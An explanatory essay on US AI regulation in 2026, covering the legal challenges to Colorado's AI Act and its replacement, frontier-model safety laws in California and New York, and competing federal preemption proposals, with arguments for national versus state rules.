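Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first broad state law on AI. It required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Legislators had already delayed the law until June 2026 when xAI sued. The company filed its suit on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026).

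The federal government joined the case two weeks later. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was its first intervention against a state AI law. Unlike xAI, the Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

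No court ruled on either argument. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, which takes effect in January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it mostly requires companies to tell people about the tools and keep records, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

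Federal pressure was only one reason for Colorado's retreat. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists that pressure among several signs of growing concern about overregulation, along with the European Union's decision to delay its own AI law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation in which technology companies warned that they might avoid the state. Even the original law's sponsor called it "pretty aggressive", CBS News reports. It is hard to say what Colorado would have done without the lawsuits, but they made the old law harder to keep.

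The FTC kept arguing against Colorado's old law after the state had repealed it. On 1 July its two commissioners voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The reasoning, taken from the executive order, is that a rule against discrimination may force a developer to change a truthful answer and so deceive its customers. This reasoning fits Colorado's law badly, because software that ranks job applicants makes a prediction about them, and adjusting a prediction is not obviously a lie. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

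xAI then sued to stop a narrower Minnesota law, which bans services that let users create fake nude pictures of real people. CBS News' *Elon Musk's xAI sues to stop Minnesota law banning nudification technology* reports that xAI argued the law was so broad that it could cover pictures of shirtless men. The Justice Department backed the company in August, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right*.

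In November the Justice Department announced a new task force that would absorb the one from the executive order. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* describes the new task force's main job as coordinating criminal and civil cases involving AI, so challenges to state laws may become a lower priority.

### State laws on the most powerful models

Other states have regulated frontier models, the most capable ones, because they might cause catastrophes. California's law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and describe their safety checks when they release a new model. They must report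 serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers much the same companies and also requires them to publish a safety plan. They have 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has developed its own frontier AI law.

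These laws have influenced Congress. In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill with the same revenue threshold and similar safety plans. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who thought the bill drew on all three states' laws. The bill went further than those laws by requiring independent audits every six months and allowing fines of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop models.

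### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers regarding risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, so a resident harmed by an AI product could sue for negligence. They could also protect children, set terms for their own purchases and regulate how businesses use AI.

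On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Lawyers call this a floor, while a law that stops states from going further is a ceiling. Suppose Congress gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. Under a ceiling, California could not require a report within 24 hours, even when lives were in danger. Under a floor it could, but it could not replace the federal deadline with a 15-day deadline of its own.

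It is not always clear which law protects people more. A state might require faster reports but from fewer companies, and a court would then have to decide whether the state's law could remain in force.

| Proposal | State laws it would override |
|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Only laws that conflict with the federal one |
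| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only laws less strict than the federal one |

Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes the Blackburn draft. None of these proposals has become law, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to Trahan's changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

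The FRONTIER Act expires with the current Congress, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes a ceiling unlikely. But with 56 senators they will need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. If Congress does nothing, the state laws will stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

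### One national rule or many state ones

One argument for a national rule is that AI crosses state borders. If someone in Ohio uses a model to attack a hospital in Florida, a California safety law may be the only one that could have required the developer to prevent it. Most other states would benefit from California's law without having a say in it. By Oates's reasoning, spillovers this large favour letting the federal government decide. The federal government also has classified intelligence and weapons experts, so it is much better placed than a state to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

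Complying with different state laws also costs money. A company may have to file similar reports in several states, each with its own definitions and deadlines, and a small company has fewer lawyers to do it. The industry group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that a single national rule would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption it assumes would follow. Many of the 131 laws deal with particular uses, such as fake nude images, so not all of them add to the cost of building a model.

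Defenders of state authority point out that Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. If it overrode state laws without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, companies would no longer face a patchwork of laws, but they would have few rules to follow. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that state lawmakers have held technology companies to account while Congress has stalled. States can also try out rules that federal bills later copy, as the June draft did.

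A state law can be constitutional even if it affects other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The executive order suggests suing states for regulating beyond their borders, and this ruling makes such suits harder to win.

AI companies have not been consistent on state regulation. In 2024 Musk supported a California bill on frontier models, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and the governor vetoed. In 2026 Musk's company sued Colorado and Minnesota. Anthropic endorsed the less strict law that California passed in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported New York's law while asking for a national standard. OpenAI's president helped fund a political group that campaigned against one of the New York law's sponsors.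 CCIA, a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in 2026, but he signed it.

Companies have an interest in weak rules, but they may also prefer a moderate state law to the risk of a stricter one. Large developers can also afford safety reports more easily than new competitors can. Companies' support for or opposition to a law is therefore weak evidence of whether the law is good.

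The case for a national rule is strongest for testing the models themselves, where a federal minimum standard would give every state some protection. Uniformity matters less for how a landlord or an employer uses AI, since that mostly affects people in one state. A federal rule that barred states from setting stricter standards would be riskier than a minimum if someone captured the federal government. California's incident reports go to its own emergency office, so state officials would still learn about a dangerous model if the federal government stopped requesting this information or didn't share it.
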